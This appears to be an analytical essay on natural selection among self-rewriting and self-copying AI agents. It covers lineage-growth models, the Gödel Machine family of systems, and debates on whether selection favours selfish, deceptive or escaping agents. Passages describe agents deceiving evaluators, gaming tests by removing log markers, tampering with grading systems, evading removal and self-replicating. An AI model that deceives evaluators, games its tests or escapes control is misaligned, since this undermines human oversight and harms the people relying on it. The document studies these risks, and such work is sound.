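This is the replicator-mutator equation before dividing by the total, except that there are infinitely many types and descendants never return to an earlier type. Every generation therefore consists of new programs, so the shares never settle into a fixed mixture, and mean fitness can rise, fall or fluctuate forever. In the simplest counterexample to steady progress, each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself. Mean fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no better programs to select.

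### The lineage exponent

Start with one agent running program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the expected number of its descendants after s generations. Each generation multiplies that number by the mean fitness of the descendants alive at the time, so

Zₙ(s) = f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁

The lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

The lineage exponent uses the arithmetic mean of fitness within each generation and the geometric mean across generations. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, but only 70% of its successors share its design and the rest can't reproduce. Its lineage exponent is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A program with a fitness of 1.5 whose successors fail only 5% of the time has an exponent of 1.425, so it wins in the long run, much as a robust type can beat a faster one when copying errors are common.

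The limit doesn't always exist. Harris gives the example of a lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks, each so much longer than all the earlier ones that it dominates the average. The running geometric mean then swings between 1 and 2 forever. In such cases, the highest and lowest values it keeps approaching serve as the upper and lower exponents.

The exponents determine which lineages last. Divide the population into two groups, S and T, and suppose that S's lower exponent is greater than T's upper exponent. Choose two numbers between them, with a < b. After enough generations, T has at most aᵗ agents and S has at least bᵗ, so T's share is at most

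1 / (1 + (b/a)ᵗ)

This goes to zero, so S takes over. By the extinction criterion, a group dies out, meaning its share goes to zero, if its upper exponent is below the whole population's lower exponent. The proof is almost the same, with the whole population in place of S.

If S's upper exponent is greater than T's but its lower exponent isn't, S survives but may not take over. Its share comes arbitrarily close to 100% again and again, but T may recover in between.

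One lineage can displace another even when their exponents are equal. Suppose one lineage always has a fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second lineage's numbers fall in proportion to 1/t, so its share goes to zero. As in the earlier example of share loss, the first lineage's advantage shrinks too slowly for the second to keep its share.

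A program's exponent can never be higher than its designer's, because everything its lineage produces also belongs to the designer's lineage. But the exponent can fall when a successor loses access to the best designs. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1, and the change is ½ in the first generation, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. The first program's exponent is 2, a fitness that its descendants approach but never reach. A single step down lowers the exponent permanently, because the remaining steps are too small to make up the loss. Programs with such a step in their ancestry may leave many descendants for a while, but their combined share eventually goes to zero.

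### When present fitness misleads

Suppose three programs each have one successor per generation in the tree. P's line stays at a fitness of 1.2. Q starts at 1.0, and each successor gains 0.05 until the line reaches 1.5. R starts at 1.5, and each successor loses 0.1 until the line can no longer reproduce. The table shows Q and R competing separately against P, each starting from equal shares.

| Generation | Q's fitness | Q's share against P | R's fitness | R's share against P |
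|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 39% | 1.1 | 61% |
| 9 | 1.45 | 49% | 0.6 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 53% | 0.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 91% | – | 0% |

Q loses share for four generations, holds steady for one and passes half of the population in the tenth. R does the opposite. The lineage exponents (1.2 for P, 1.5 for Q and 0 for R) give the right order from the start, but calculating them requires knowing what each line will eventually design.

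The contest between P and R also shows that mean fitness can fall while selection is working. Mean fitness starts at 1.35 and drops to about 1.01 by the seventh generation, because R's designs deteriorate faster than selection can remove them. During this decline, the second sum in the Price equation outweighs the first. Mean fitness then recovers to 1.2 as P takes over.

Q's eventual success depends on surviving the early generations. If each successor gained only 0.01, Q's share would fall to about 13%, and Q wouldn't pass half until the 43rd generation. In a population of ten, 13% is about one agent, so Q might easily die out by chance before its improvements were large enough to raise its share. Harris's model leaves out this danger because it tracks expected numbers.

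### What locking adds

R had a good design and lost it. A lineage can guard against such a loss if its programs sometimes propose copies of themselves. Harris considers two such conditions.

The weaker condition requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, but mean fitness still needn't settle. Suppose a main line has a fitness of 1, and half of its successors continue the line. The other half have a fitness of 0 if they are born in an odd generation and 0.5 if they are born in an even one. Half of the successors of a program with fitness 0.5 keep that fitness, and the rest can't reproduce. This meets the condition with η = 0.5, but mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.625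 forever.

The stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and makes only locked copies of itself. If R locks 10% of its successors, its line still deteriorates, but the locked copies of the original program multiply by 1.5 per generation. After t generations there are 0.1 × 1.25ᵗ of them for each P agent, so they outnumber P from the eleventh generation on.

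This insurance also slows progress, because locked copies can't contribute to it. If Q locks 10% of its successors, its share falls to 37% instead of 39%, and it passes half at generation 12 instead of 10.

Harris's main theorem concerns locking when fitness has an upper limit, f*. Mean fitness then converges to f*, and the share of programs that fall short of f* by any given amount goes to zero. The proof compares two growth rates. Choose a threshold a just below f*, and separate the locked programs with fitness above a from everything else. Each program outside the locked group adds a limited number of successors to that outside population:

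- A program with fitness a or less adds at most a successors.
- An unlocked program with fitness above a adds at most (1 − η)f*, since it sends at least a fraction η of its successors into the locked group. If a is close enough to f*, this is also less than a.

The outside population therefore grows by at most a factor of a per generation. At least one locked line has a fitness above a, so it grows faster and the locked group takes over. The same argument works for any threshold below f*, however close.

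Mean fitness can converge to f* even if no program reaches it. For example, if successive designs in a line have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, mean fitness converges to 1 because locked copies of later designs keep displacing locked copies of earlier ones.

The theorem concerns shares of the population, so the less fit programs may still be growing in number. Harris points out that this matters if one bad program could cause a catastrophe. Even when nearly all programs are close to f*, the expected harm from the few that aren't can outweigh everything else.

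Locking is also a demanding condition, because it has to hold for every program, including badly designed ones, and a locked copy has to keep its fitness forever. In practice, the jobs that earn an agent its compute may change, and an exact copy of an old design could then become less fit.

### When fitness has no limit

If there is always a much fitter program to discover, locking guarantees much less. Mean fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values, but a large fraction of the population can have zero fitness.

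Suppose the programs on a main line become fitter so quickly that each one's successors outnumber the rest of the population. Suppose also that each program locks 10% of its successors, uses 1% to continue the line and gives the other 89% designs that can't reproduce. About 89% of the population then has a fitness of zero in every generation. These failures leave no descendants, but the next program on the main line produces a new and much larger set. The locked copies can't crowd them out because the newest design always outgrows all the earlier ones combined.

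Harris leaves open whether mean fitness can also keep returning to low values in such a population. A benchmark score avoids the problem, because no agent can solve more than 100% of the tasks. But a bounded score limits fitness only if people also limit how much compute an agent gets for a given score.

### Deceiving the evaluators

Suppose people allocate compute partly according to how useful an agent seems to them. An agent can then gain fitness by being useful or by misleading its evaluators. Harris models this by adding the two contributions:

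fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Under the model's assumptions, an agent can have any combination of capability and deception, and it passes each to its successors independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the contributions of both converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 1.0 and deception up to 0.5, mean fitness converges to 1.5, which is possible only if both are at their limits. The fitness of an honest line with the best possible capability stays at 1.0, so its share of the population goes to zero.

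Selection pushes both deception and quality of work to the maximum because the two are independent. If deceiving people took effort away from an agent's work, the population would move towards whichever combination gave the highest total, which might be little deception, or a lot of deception and mediocre work. Selection would still favour deception wherever some of it raised the total.

Harris suggests allocating compute based on automated test results, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. Agents could still exploit flaws in the tests, as one agent did by removing markers from its logs.

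### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several groups have built systems in which coding agents rewrite themselves. Most of these systems are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Goedel Machines* describes a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change will help.

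Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. Its system starts with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights never change, but the agent can rewrite the code around them. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent, which studies the logs of its own test results, chooses a feature to add and writes a modified version of itself. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive.

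About half of the new agents could no longer edit code, so the system discarded them. It kept the rest, however badly they scored. An agent's chance of being the next parent rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but it never reaches zero. In a simple version of this rule, the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring would then have half the chance of an agent that scores 20% and has none.

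The best agent in the main run descended from weaker ones. It scored 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later descendants more than made up the loss. Scores on a few dozen tasks are noisy, so part of each dip may have been chance.

Comparisons with restricted versions of the system are more informative. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The first agent scored 14% on it.

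| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad modification handicaps all later agents, as in R's line. The system made almost no progress that way. A version that always chose the best agent did better, but it would exclude a program like Q from the start. The gap between this version and the full system on Polyglot was only four tasks out of 50. But the full system averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its own score was not a fluke.

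Weak agents persist in the archive because Zhang and colleagues designed it to keep them. An archived agent is a file that needs no compute until the system picks it as a parent. Agents can't remove or replace one another, or change the rule that picks parents. In an open population, where an agent has to keep running to leave copies, the same weak ancestors could disappear long before a descendant made use of their designs. So the experiment is evidence that weaker agents can be valuable ancestors, but it doesn't show that they would survive without someone to preserve them.

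An archive also differs from locking in Harris's sense. Locked copies of a weak program compete for compute and lose share to fitter ones, while an archive keeps one copy of every working design, good or bad.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats an agent's score as a sign of how well it will improve itself. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that high-scoring agents sometimes have less successful descendants than lower-scoring agents do.

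Their system judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for a lineage. It adds up every test that members of the clade have passed or failed:

clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore become a favoured parent if its descendants do well. The system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's clade score, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the clade has taken fewer tests, so agents with little evidence against them still have a chance of being picked.

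To test whether the clade score predicts improvement better, Wang and colleagues correlated each measure with the best score that an agent's descendants achieved. To avoid circularity, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, when agents with more test results counted for more, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.78 for the clade score. When all agents counted equally, the correlations were closer, at 0.41 and 0.51. On Polyglot, the clade score was clearly the better predictor under both weightings.

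The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced only slightly better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine. After 800 tests, its best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On Polyglot, the best agents solved 30.5% and 27.1%. Each gap is about two tasks out of 60. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 58% less computing time on SWE-bench and 85% less on Polyglot, partly because it could test some agents while others were still writing successors.

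The clade score and the lineage exponent both credit an agent for its descendants. Wang and colleagues use the clade score to look for the single best agent at the end of a limited search, whereas the exponent measures the growth of all descendants over an unlimited time. The clade score is also calculated from past results, so when P and Q have no descendants yet, it ranks Q below P, just as a direct comparison of fitness does. Q benefits only after the system has given it enough chances to produce better successors.

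Wang and colleagues prove that, given the exact eventual quality of each clade's best agent, the system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume, among other simplifications, that only the final agent matters and that proofs use none of the search budget. In practice, the system has to estimate that quality from a few hundred tests.

### Systems from 2026

Some later systems let lineages learn from each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but gave the agents more evidence to base their modifications on. An agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. In the second case, it tries to work out what the other agent did differently and builds that into its own code, rather than copying the other agent's code.

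The new system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same agent and had the same number of tests and modifications. The new system's best agent solved 93% of 60 Polyglot tasks, compared with 78% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent. When the new system ran without comparisons between lineages, its best agent solved 75%. On SWE-bench, the new system led by 78% to 73%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of these experiments limited the number of separate runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

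In this system, a better agent can also learn from an archived agent with a low overall score if that agent solved a task the better one failed. Such learning also falls outside Harris's model, in which each program has a single designer and lineages neither communicate nor combine their code. In the model, a lineage that has lost access to the best designs can never regain it, but a lineage that can learn from others may recover by adopting a rival's method, which is a form of conversion.

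*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) mentions two more such systems. Group-Evolving Agents combines different branches of the tree when it modifies an agent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a reviewer that assesses agents before the full test and evolves along with them. The paper's own system also uses a judge to compare agents before any test has finished. This saves time, but if an agent can gain offspring by impressing a judge, selection may favour skill at impressing the judge as well as skill at the work, as in Harris's model of deception.

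In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determined what kind of improvement each agent attempted. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agents can rewrite. Each agent contains one component that does the task and another that modifies both components. The researchers evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The transferred agents were still good at generating improved successors, and nearly all of the benefit came from the modifying component. So skill at designing successors can be inherited separately from skill at the current task.

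The experiments in *Hyperagents* kept the tasks and language models fixed, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. The system kept an archive, and versions without one made little or no progress. In the main experiments, people wrote the rule for choosing parents. In preliminary tests, the system could modify that rule, so the agents' own code could begin to affect which of them had successors.

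## Who decides which agents are copied

In the self-rewriting systems of 2025 and 2026, people chose the tests, and the test results largely determined which agents had successors. Similarly, a company runs more instances of a commercial model while customers pay for them and withdraws the model when customers stop paying. The replicator equation still describes how the shares of such agents change, but each type's growth rate depends on what people want to copy. An agent that copies itself inefficiently can therefore spread if customers like its work.

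### The argument that selection favours selfish agents

Hendrycks expects competition to erode this human influence. He argues in four steps that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish:

1. Companies, armies and individuals will adapt many different agents to their own purposes. New agents will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others, so the conditions for natural selection will hold.
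2. Organisations that delegate more to AI will outcompete those that delegate less. People will check the agents' work carefully at first, then stop checking to save money, and eventually let agents manage other agents and design new ones.
3. Once people have little control over which agents spread, selection will favour selfish ones. An agent with orders never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. Agents that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off.
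4. The mechanisms that lead people and animals to help each other won't protect people from AI. A far more capable agent would gain little from exchanging favours with us. We are also less closely related to AI agents than to cows, and a group of agents would do better without human members. Even an agent that discovered moral truths might not act on them, or they might not favour people.

The conditions in the first step are easy to meet, but they don't determine what selection will favour. Wheat also meets them, and farmers have bred it to be useful to people.

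The evidence for the loss of control comes from the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's language models learn abilities that their developers didn't foresee. Developers have given up some understanding of their systems for better performance, but they still decide which systems to train and release.

Lawbreaking agents spread only if the gains from breaking the law outweigh the penalties. Suppose breaking the law makes these agents grow 2% a month faster, but owners catch and shut down 3% of them each month. Their numbers then fall by about 1% a month relative to law-abiding agents. If owners check less often and catch only 1% a month, the lawbreaking agents gain share. So selection favours them only if competition leads owners to check rarely enough.

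Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Loving parents can be selfish in this sense, because caring for their children helps spread their own genes. Similarly, an agent that sincerely cares about its customers could outgrow its rivals if the care pays for itself.

### Breeding and blind selection

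Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI systems evolve more like farm animals than like wild ones. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who describes evolving populations by their position in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Some populations are clear cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating.

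| Dimension | Clear cases of natural selection | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and sex | Copying errors or deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small steps | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals, whose ideas developers borrow |
| Direction | Variation without foresight | Designers predict what a change will do |

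Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as AI lineages become tangled by borrowing from one another. This is true of selection among lineages, but selection may still act on strategies, which can also spread by imitation. A trick for evading safety checks could even spread faster if developers or agents borrowed it from other lineages.

Their argument depends mainly on the last row. A breeder can select for docility, obedience and lack of aggression, and competition between breeders doesn't change this as long as buyers want docile animals. Similarly, fierce competition between AI companies might produce increasingly obliging agents.

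Boudry and Friederich accept that if superintelligent AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, they could evolve the same drive for survival and dominance as wild animals, which would gravely endanger human societies.

### How close AI is to going feral

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But they think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Boudry's 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objections at length and answers them.

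One objection is that nobody controls the copying of models whose weights are public. Many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions spread. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Dog breeders wanted different things, so they bred dogs in many directions. That is reassuring only if AI users also want different things. If most reward whatever holds their attention, their separate choices will push agents in the same direction.

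Müller and colleagues also point out that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas people select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass grandmasters without having become harder to control. However, a chess program can only output moves, while an agent with access to other computers may be able to interfere with the test that determines its success.

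*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This shows that people who choose the test don't necessarily control the result. It doesn't meet Boudry's standard for evolved deception, which would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. Boudry also notes that companies retrain models that behave deceptively. But retraining can select only against the deception that companies detect, and Harris's model shows how selection can favour deception that goes undetected.

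Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem because its agents improve their own ability to write code, while Boudry calls it breeding because people set the tests. Boudry's description fits the published system better, since its agents couldn't make copies outside the testing procedure.

Even so, Boudry thinks that self-copying agents will probably escape eventually, by accident or deliberate release. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect attempts to remove them would select for agents that evade removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But he expects a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades and could use well-behaved AI to hunt down the escaped agents.

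The record with computer viruses is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them don't mutate. Suppose 10,000 escaped agents each make ten copies and then stop, the surviving copies do the same, and defenders delete 95% of the copies in each generation. Each agent leaves half a surviving copy on average, so the population dies out after about 14 generations, having made about 200,000 copies. If one of those copies were a variant that lost only 85% of its own copies, it would leave 1.5 survivors on average, and its descendants could spread.

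If one copy in a million were such a variant by accident, the chance that any appeared before the population died out would be less than one in five. But if the agents rewrote their copies to avoid deletion and one rewrite in a thousand worked, about 200 variants would appear. The danger from escaped agents therefore depends heavily on whether they can improve their own methods of evasion.

### Whether AI systems can copy and sustain themselves

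*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights, the agent's code and the software environment it needs.

By August 2025, models had many of the skills needed for autonomous replication. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they could set up cloud servers, write self-spreading code and extract their own weights from systems with simple security. But autonomous replication was estimated to require the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

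*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) went further in May, reporting that models could break into other machines and copy themselves there. It also cites an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would have grown from two hours for GPT-5 to about a day by October 2026, still well short of weeks.

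An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. The rating is based on two 2025 studies, one weakly in favour and one weakly against. Neither study showed a model continuing to replicate without help while obtaining resources, avoiding detection and expanding its computing power.

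A single successful copy doesn't show that a population could sustain itself. Suppose making a lasting copy takes five steps, such as getting access to a machine and paying for it, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each. It then succeeds in about a third of its attempts. Unless it can make more than three attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average and its lineage dies out.

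### A market for self-copying machines

Agents might not have to escape to displace more useful ones. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), firms buy machines on an open market and decide how much electricity to give them. But each machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines and how much into consumer goods, and it installs itself on every machine it builds.

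Each machine wears out after one generation. A machine of type h uses its first h units of output to make h copies of itself, then turns the rest into goods. The type with h = 1 makes as many goods for people as it can while still replacing itself. A higher h makes a machine more efficient at producing copies but less efficient at producing goods.

As an example, suppose that H machines with E units of electricity produce

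output = 4HE/(H + E)

With 1,000 units of electricity, people get the most goods from 1,000 machines. Each produces two units, one copy of itself and one unit of goods. Suppose a software error causes one machine in 10,000 to make 1.05 copies and 0.95 units of goods. Whether this self-promoting type spreads depends on what buyers know about it.

If the software is transparent, the market can set a separate price for each type. Suppose new machines of the self-promoting type have a price of zero. The electricity for a generation costs as much as one unit of goods, but the owner gets only 0.95 units to sell. Using more or less electricity isn't profitable either, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged, and it makes no copies.

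This protection is limited, because Ely and Szentes prove only that some sets of market prices keep self-promoting machines out. If every type of machine sold for the price of one unit of goods, owners would run the self-promoting machine like any other and it would spread, even though everyone could recognize it.

If the software is opaque, all machines must sell for the same price. The self-promoting type gets as much electricity as the others, and its numbers grow by 5% per generation while the others only replace themselves. It becomes as numerous as the others in about 190 generations. If firms run every machine, there are then about 2,000 machines, and the total supply of goods has fallen from 1,000 units to about 620.

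Types that make even more copies can then displace this one. In the only stable outcome, 3,000 machines share the electricity. Each produces one unit of output and uses all of it to replace itself, so people get nothing. No new type can do better at copying, because no machine can make more than one copy.

### Why slight opacity is enough

Ely and Szentes' main result concerns markets between these extremes. Before buying a machine, people see a noisy measure of how many copies its maker produced. As long as the measure is within the range that normal machines could produce, buyers treat the machine as normal. In the worst case for a self-promoting type, people destroy all its copies whenever the measure falls outside that range. Its fitness is then

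fitness = h × probability of escaping detection

A type of machine spreads if each one leaves more than one copy on average. A machine that makes slightly more than one copy gains in proportion to the excess. If large measurement errors are much rarer than small ones, its chance of detection rises more slowly than this gain, so a small enough excess will let the type spread however accurate the measure is.

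Suppose small errors are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer up to a maximum of a copies. For an excess of δ copies, up to a, the fitness is

(1 + δ)(1 − δ²/(2a²))

The best excess is about a², which gives a growth advantage of about a²/2 per generation. The table compares the opaque case with two levels of accuracy, on the assumption that the advantage stays constant until parity.

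| Largest error | Copies per self-promoting machine | Growth per generation | Generations from 1 in 10,000 to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 1.05 | 5% | 190 |
| 0.1 copies | 1.01 | 0.5% | 1,900 |
| 0.01 copies | 1.0001 | 0.005% | 184,000 |

Even slight opacity therefore makes the productive economy unstable, but reducing the measurement error tenfold slows the takeover by a factor of about 100. At one generation a day, it would then take about 500 years.

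The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If all errors up to 0.1 copies were equally likely, a machine with an excess of 1% would fall outside the range 5% of the time. Its fitness would be about 0.96, and it would die out. Machines with larger excesses would do worse, so the productive machines could be safe without perfect transparency.

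Buyers in the model also treat a measure at the very top of the normal range like any other in that range, although self-promoting machines are more likely to produce it. If a regulator instead destroyed the copies with the highest 0.5% of measures, making slightly more copies would no longer bring any advantage, given the errors in the second row of the table. Competing firms have no reason to destroy about 0.5% of their new machines if they believe that all these machines are normal.

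Other assumptions matter even more for present AI systems. People in the model can't replace a machine's software, while companies today choose which weights to load onto their chips. The final outcome is also fragile. Machines and electricity have a price of zero in it and firms gain nothing by running the machines, so even a small operating cost would give them a reason to stop. The theorem covers only whether a few new machines can spread in a settled economy, not the path to collapse or how long it would take.

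### When people help the agents that help them

People can also influence selection by helping agents recover from failures. In Lo and Zhao's model, a failure of shared software or infrastructure hits all agents at once with probability p per generation. "Self-directed" agents spend all their resources on copying, while "aligned" agents spend a fraction c on a service to people. After a failure, people restore each aligned agent with probability τ and each self-directed agent with probability 1 − τ. Agents may also be able to restore themselves.

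A lineage can mix the two behaviours, as in bet-hedging. Self-directed agents make more copies in normal times, and aligned agents are more likely to survive a failure. If people offer no rewards apart from restoration, and τ is above one half, the lineage grows fastest when the aligned fraction of its members is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − τ + k)/(2τ − 1)

where k is the lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by people's. If the formula gives a negative number, the best fraction is zero. If it gives a number above one, all members should be aligned. The table uses a 5% chance of failure and a service that takes 10% of an agent's resources.

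| People's accuracy, τ | Own restoration capacity relative to people's, k | Best aligned fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 45% |
| 95% | 25% | 18% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 55% | 0% |

Hendrycks argued that agents would return favours only while people had something to offer. The fourth row shows that people must also be able to direct what they offer to the agents that help them. If people restore helpful and unhelpful agents almost equally, an agent can depend entirely on people and still have no reason to help them.

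The mixed fractions require agents of the same lineage to choose independently. If identical copies all act the same way, the best strategy is usually for all of them to be aligned or none. If accuracy is perfect and the agents have no capacity of their own, they should all be aligned, because otherwise the first failure would wipe them out. If their own capacity is a quarter of people's, they should all be self-directed, whereas independent agents would do best with 26% aligned.

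Agents can lose their dependence on people in two ways. They can invest in restoring themselves, and in the model they drop the service completely once self-restoration gives more protection for the same resources. They can also become too numerous for people to help much. If people can restore only a fixed amount of compute, each agent gets less help as the population grows. If the population can keep growing without people, the aligned fraction eventually falls to zero and stays there.

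People may also stop choosing carefully. Evaluating agents takes effort, but everyone benefits from the service it encourages. Lo and Zhao show that selection among people eliminates careful evaluators in this situation, unless they receive enough of the benefit themselves and enough other people already evaluate carefully. This is less worrying over the next few decades, because human generations are long and a government can pay for evaluation out of taxes.

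Restrictions on self-directed agents can also backfire, because strong penalties may favour agents that only appear aligned or evade the restrictions if evaluation is imperfect. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can sustain some service to people, but too little for the human population to survive. How likely these outcomes are depends on p and c, which are hard to measure for real agents.

### Coordinated limits on copying

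HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, reports that Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete central control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry agrees that self-copying agents in the wild should probably be illegal. Such a limit can work even if some violations go undetected, as long as inspectors remove illegal agents faster than they spread.

Suppose a rule allows each agent one copy, and cheats make 1.05 on average. If inspectors check agents at random and shut down every cheat they find, they have to check more than 4.8% of agents per generation for the number of cheats to fall. If they recognise only half of the cheats they check, they have to check more than 9.5%. If cheats make two copies each, inspectors have to check more than half of all agents, even if they recognise every cheat they check.

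Bostrom proposes a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a dominant AI, as long as it can prevent challenges to its authority. In his 2004 essay he argued that only a singleton could keep evolution from eliminating art, humour and play. A singleton could, for instance, tax agents that do nothing but copy themselves.

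A flat tax on growth wouldn't help, because it would leave the agents' shares unchanged. To protect agents that spend 1% of their compute on other goals, a singleton would have to give them about 1% more compute than it gives their rivals. So it would have to know what agents spend their compute on, which buyers of opaque machines don't know.

A singleton's control would also have to cover every place where agents can copy themselves. If one agent in a million were out of reach and its type grew 5% per generation faster than the rest, that type would become the majority in about 280 generations. The singleton's own agents would also have to keep enforcing the rules. If enforcement used their own compute, agents that neglected it would leave more copies, as careless evaluators gain on careful ones in Lo and Zhao's model. Supplying the compute for enforcement from a shared pool could solve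 this. However, a singleton with bad goals could last as long as one with good goals.

Shulman described a different arrangement, the superorganism, in a 2010 paper about software copies of human minds, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A superorganism is a group of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Members that would accept deletion have no reason to compete over whose lineage continues, so the group can limit its numbers. Shulman thought such groups might help solve global coordination problems but could also override human values.

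A superorganism needs its members to stay like-minded. Suppose one copy in 10,000 loses its loyalty each generation, and disloyal members leave 5% more copies than loyal ones. After 100 generations, about 21% of the group is disloyal. If the group deletes all its members every 20 generations and restarts from a saved loyal version, the disloyal fraction never gets above about 0.3%.

Restarting works only if the saved version is loyal and disloyal members can't alter it or avoid deletion. Restarting also erases whatever members have learned since the last restart, unless the group can transfer this knowledge without transferring the disloyalty. A rival that kept everything it learned might therefore improve faster.

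Loyalty inside a superorganism also doesn't stop competition between superorganisms. A superorganism that limits its numbers loses share to those that don't, so restraint can last only if the groups make an enforceable agreement or one becomes powerful enough to impose limits on the rest.
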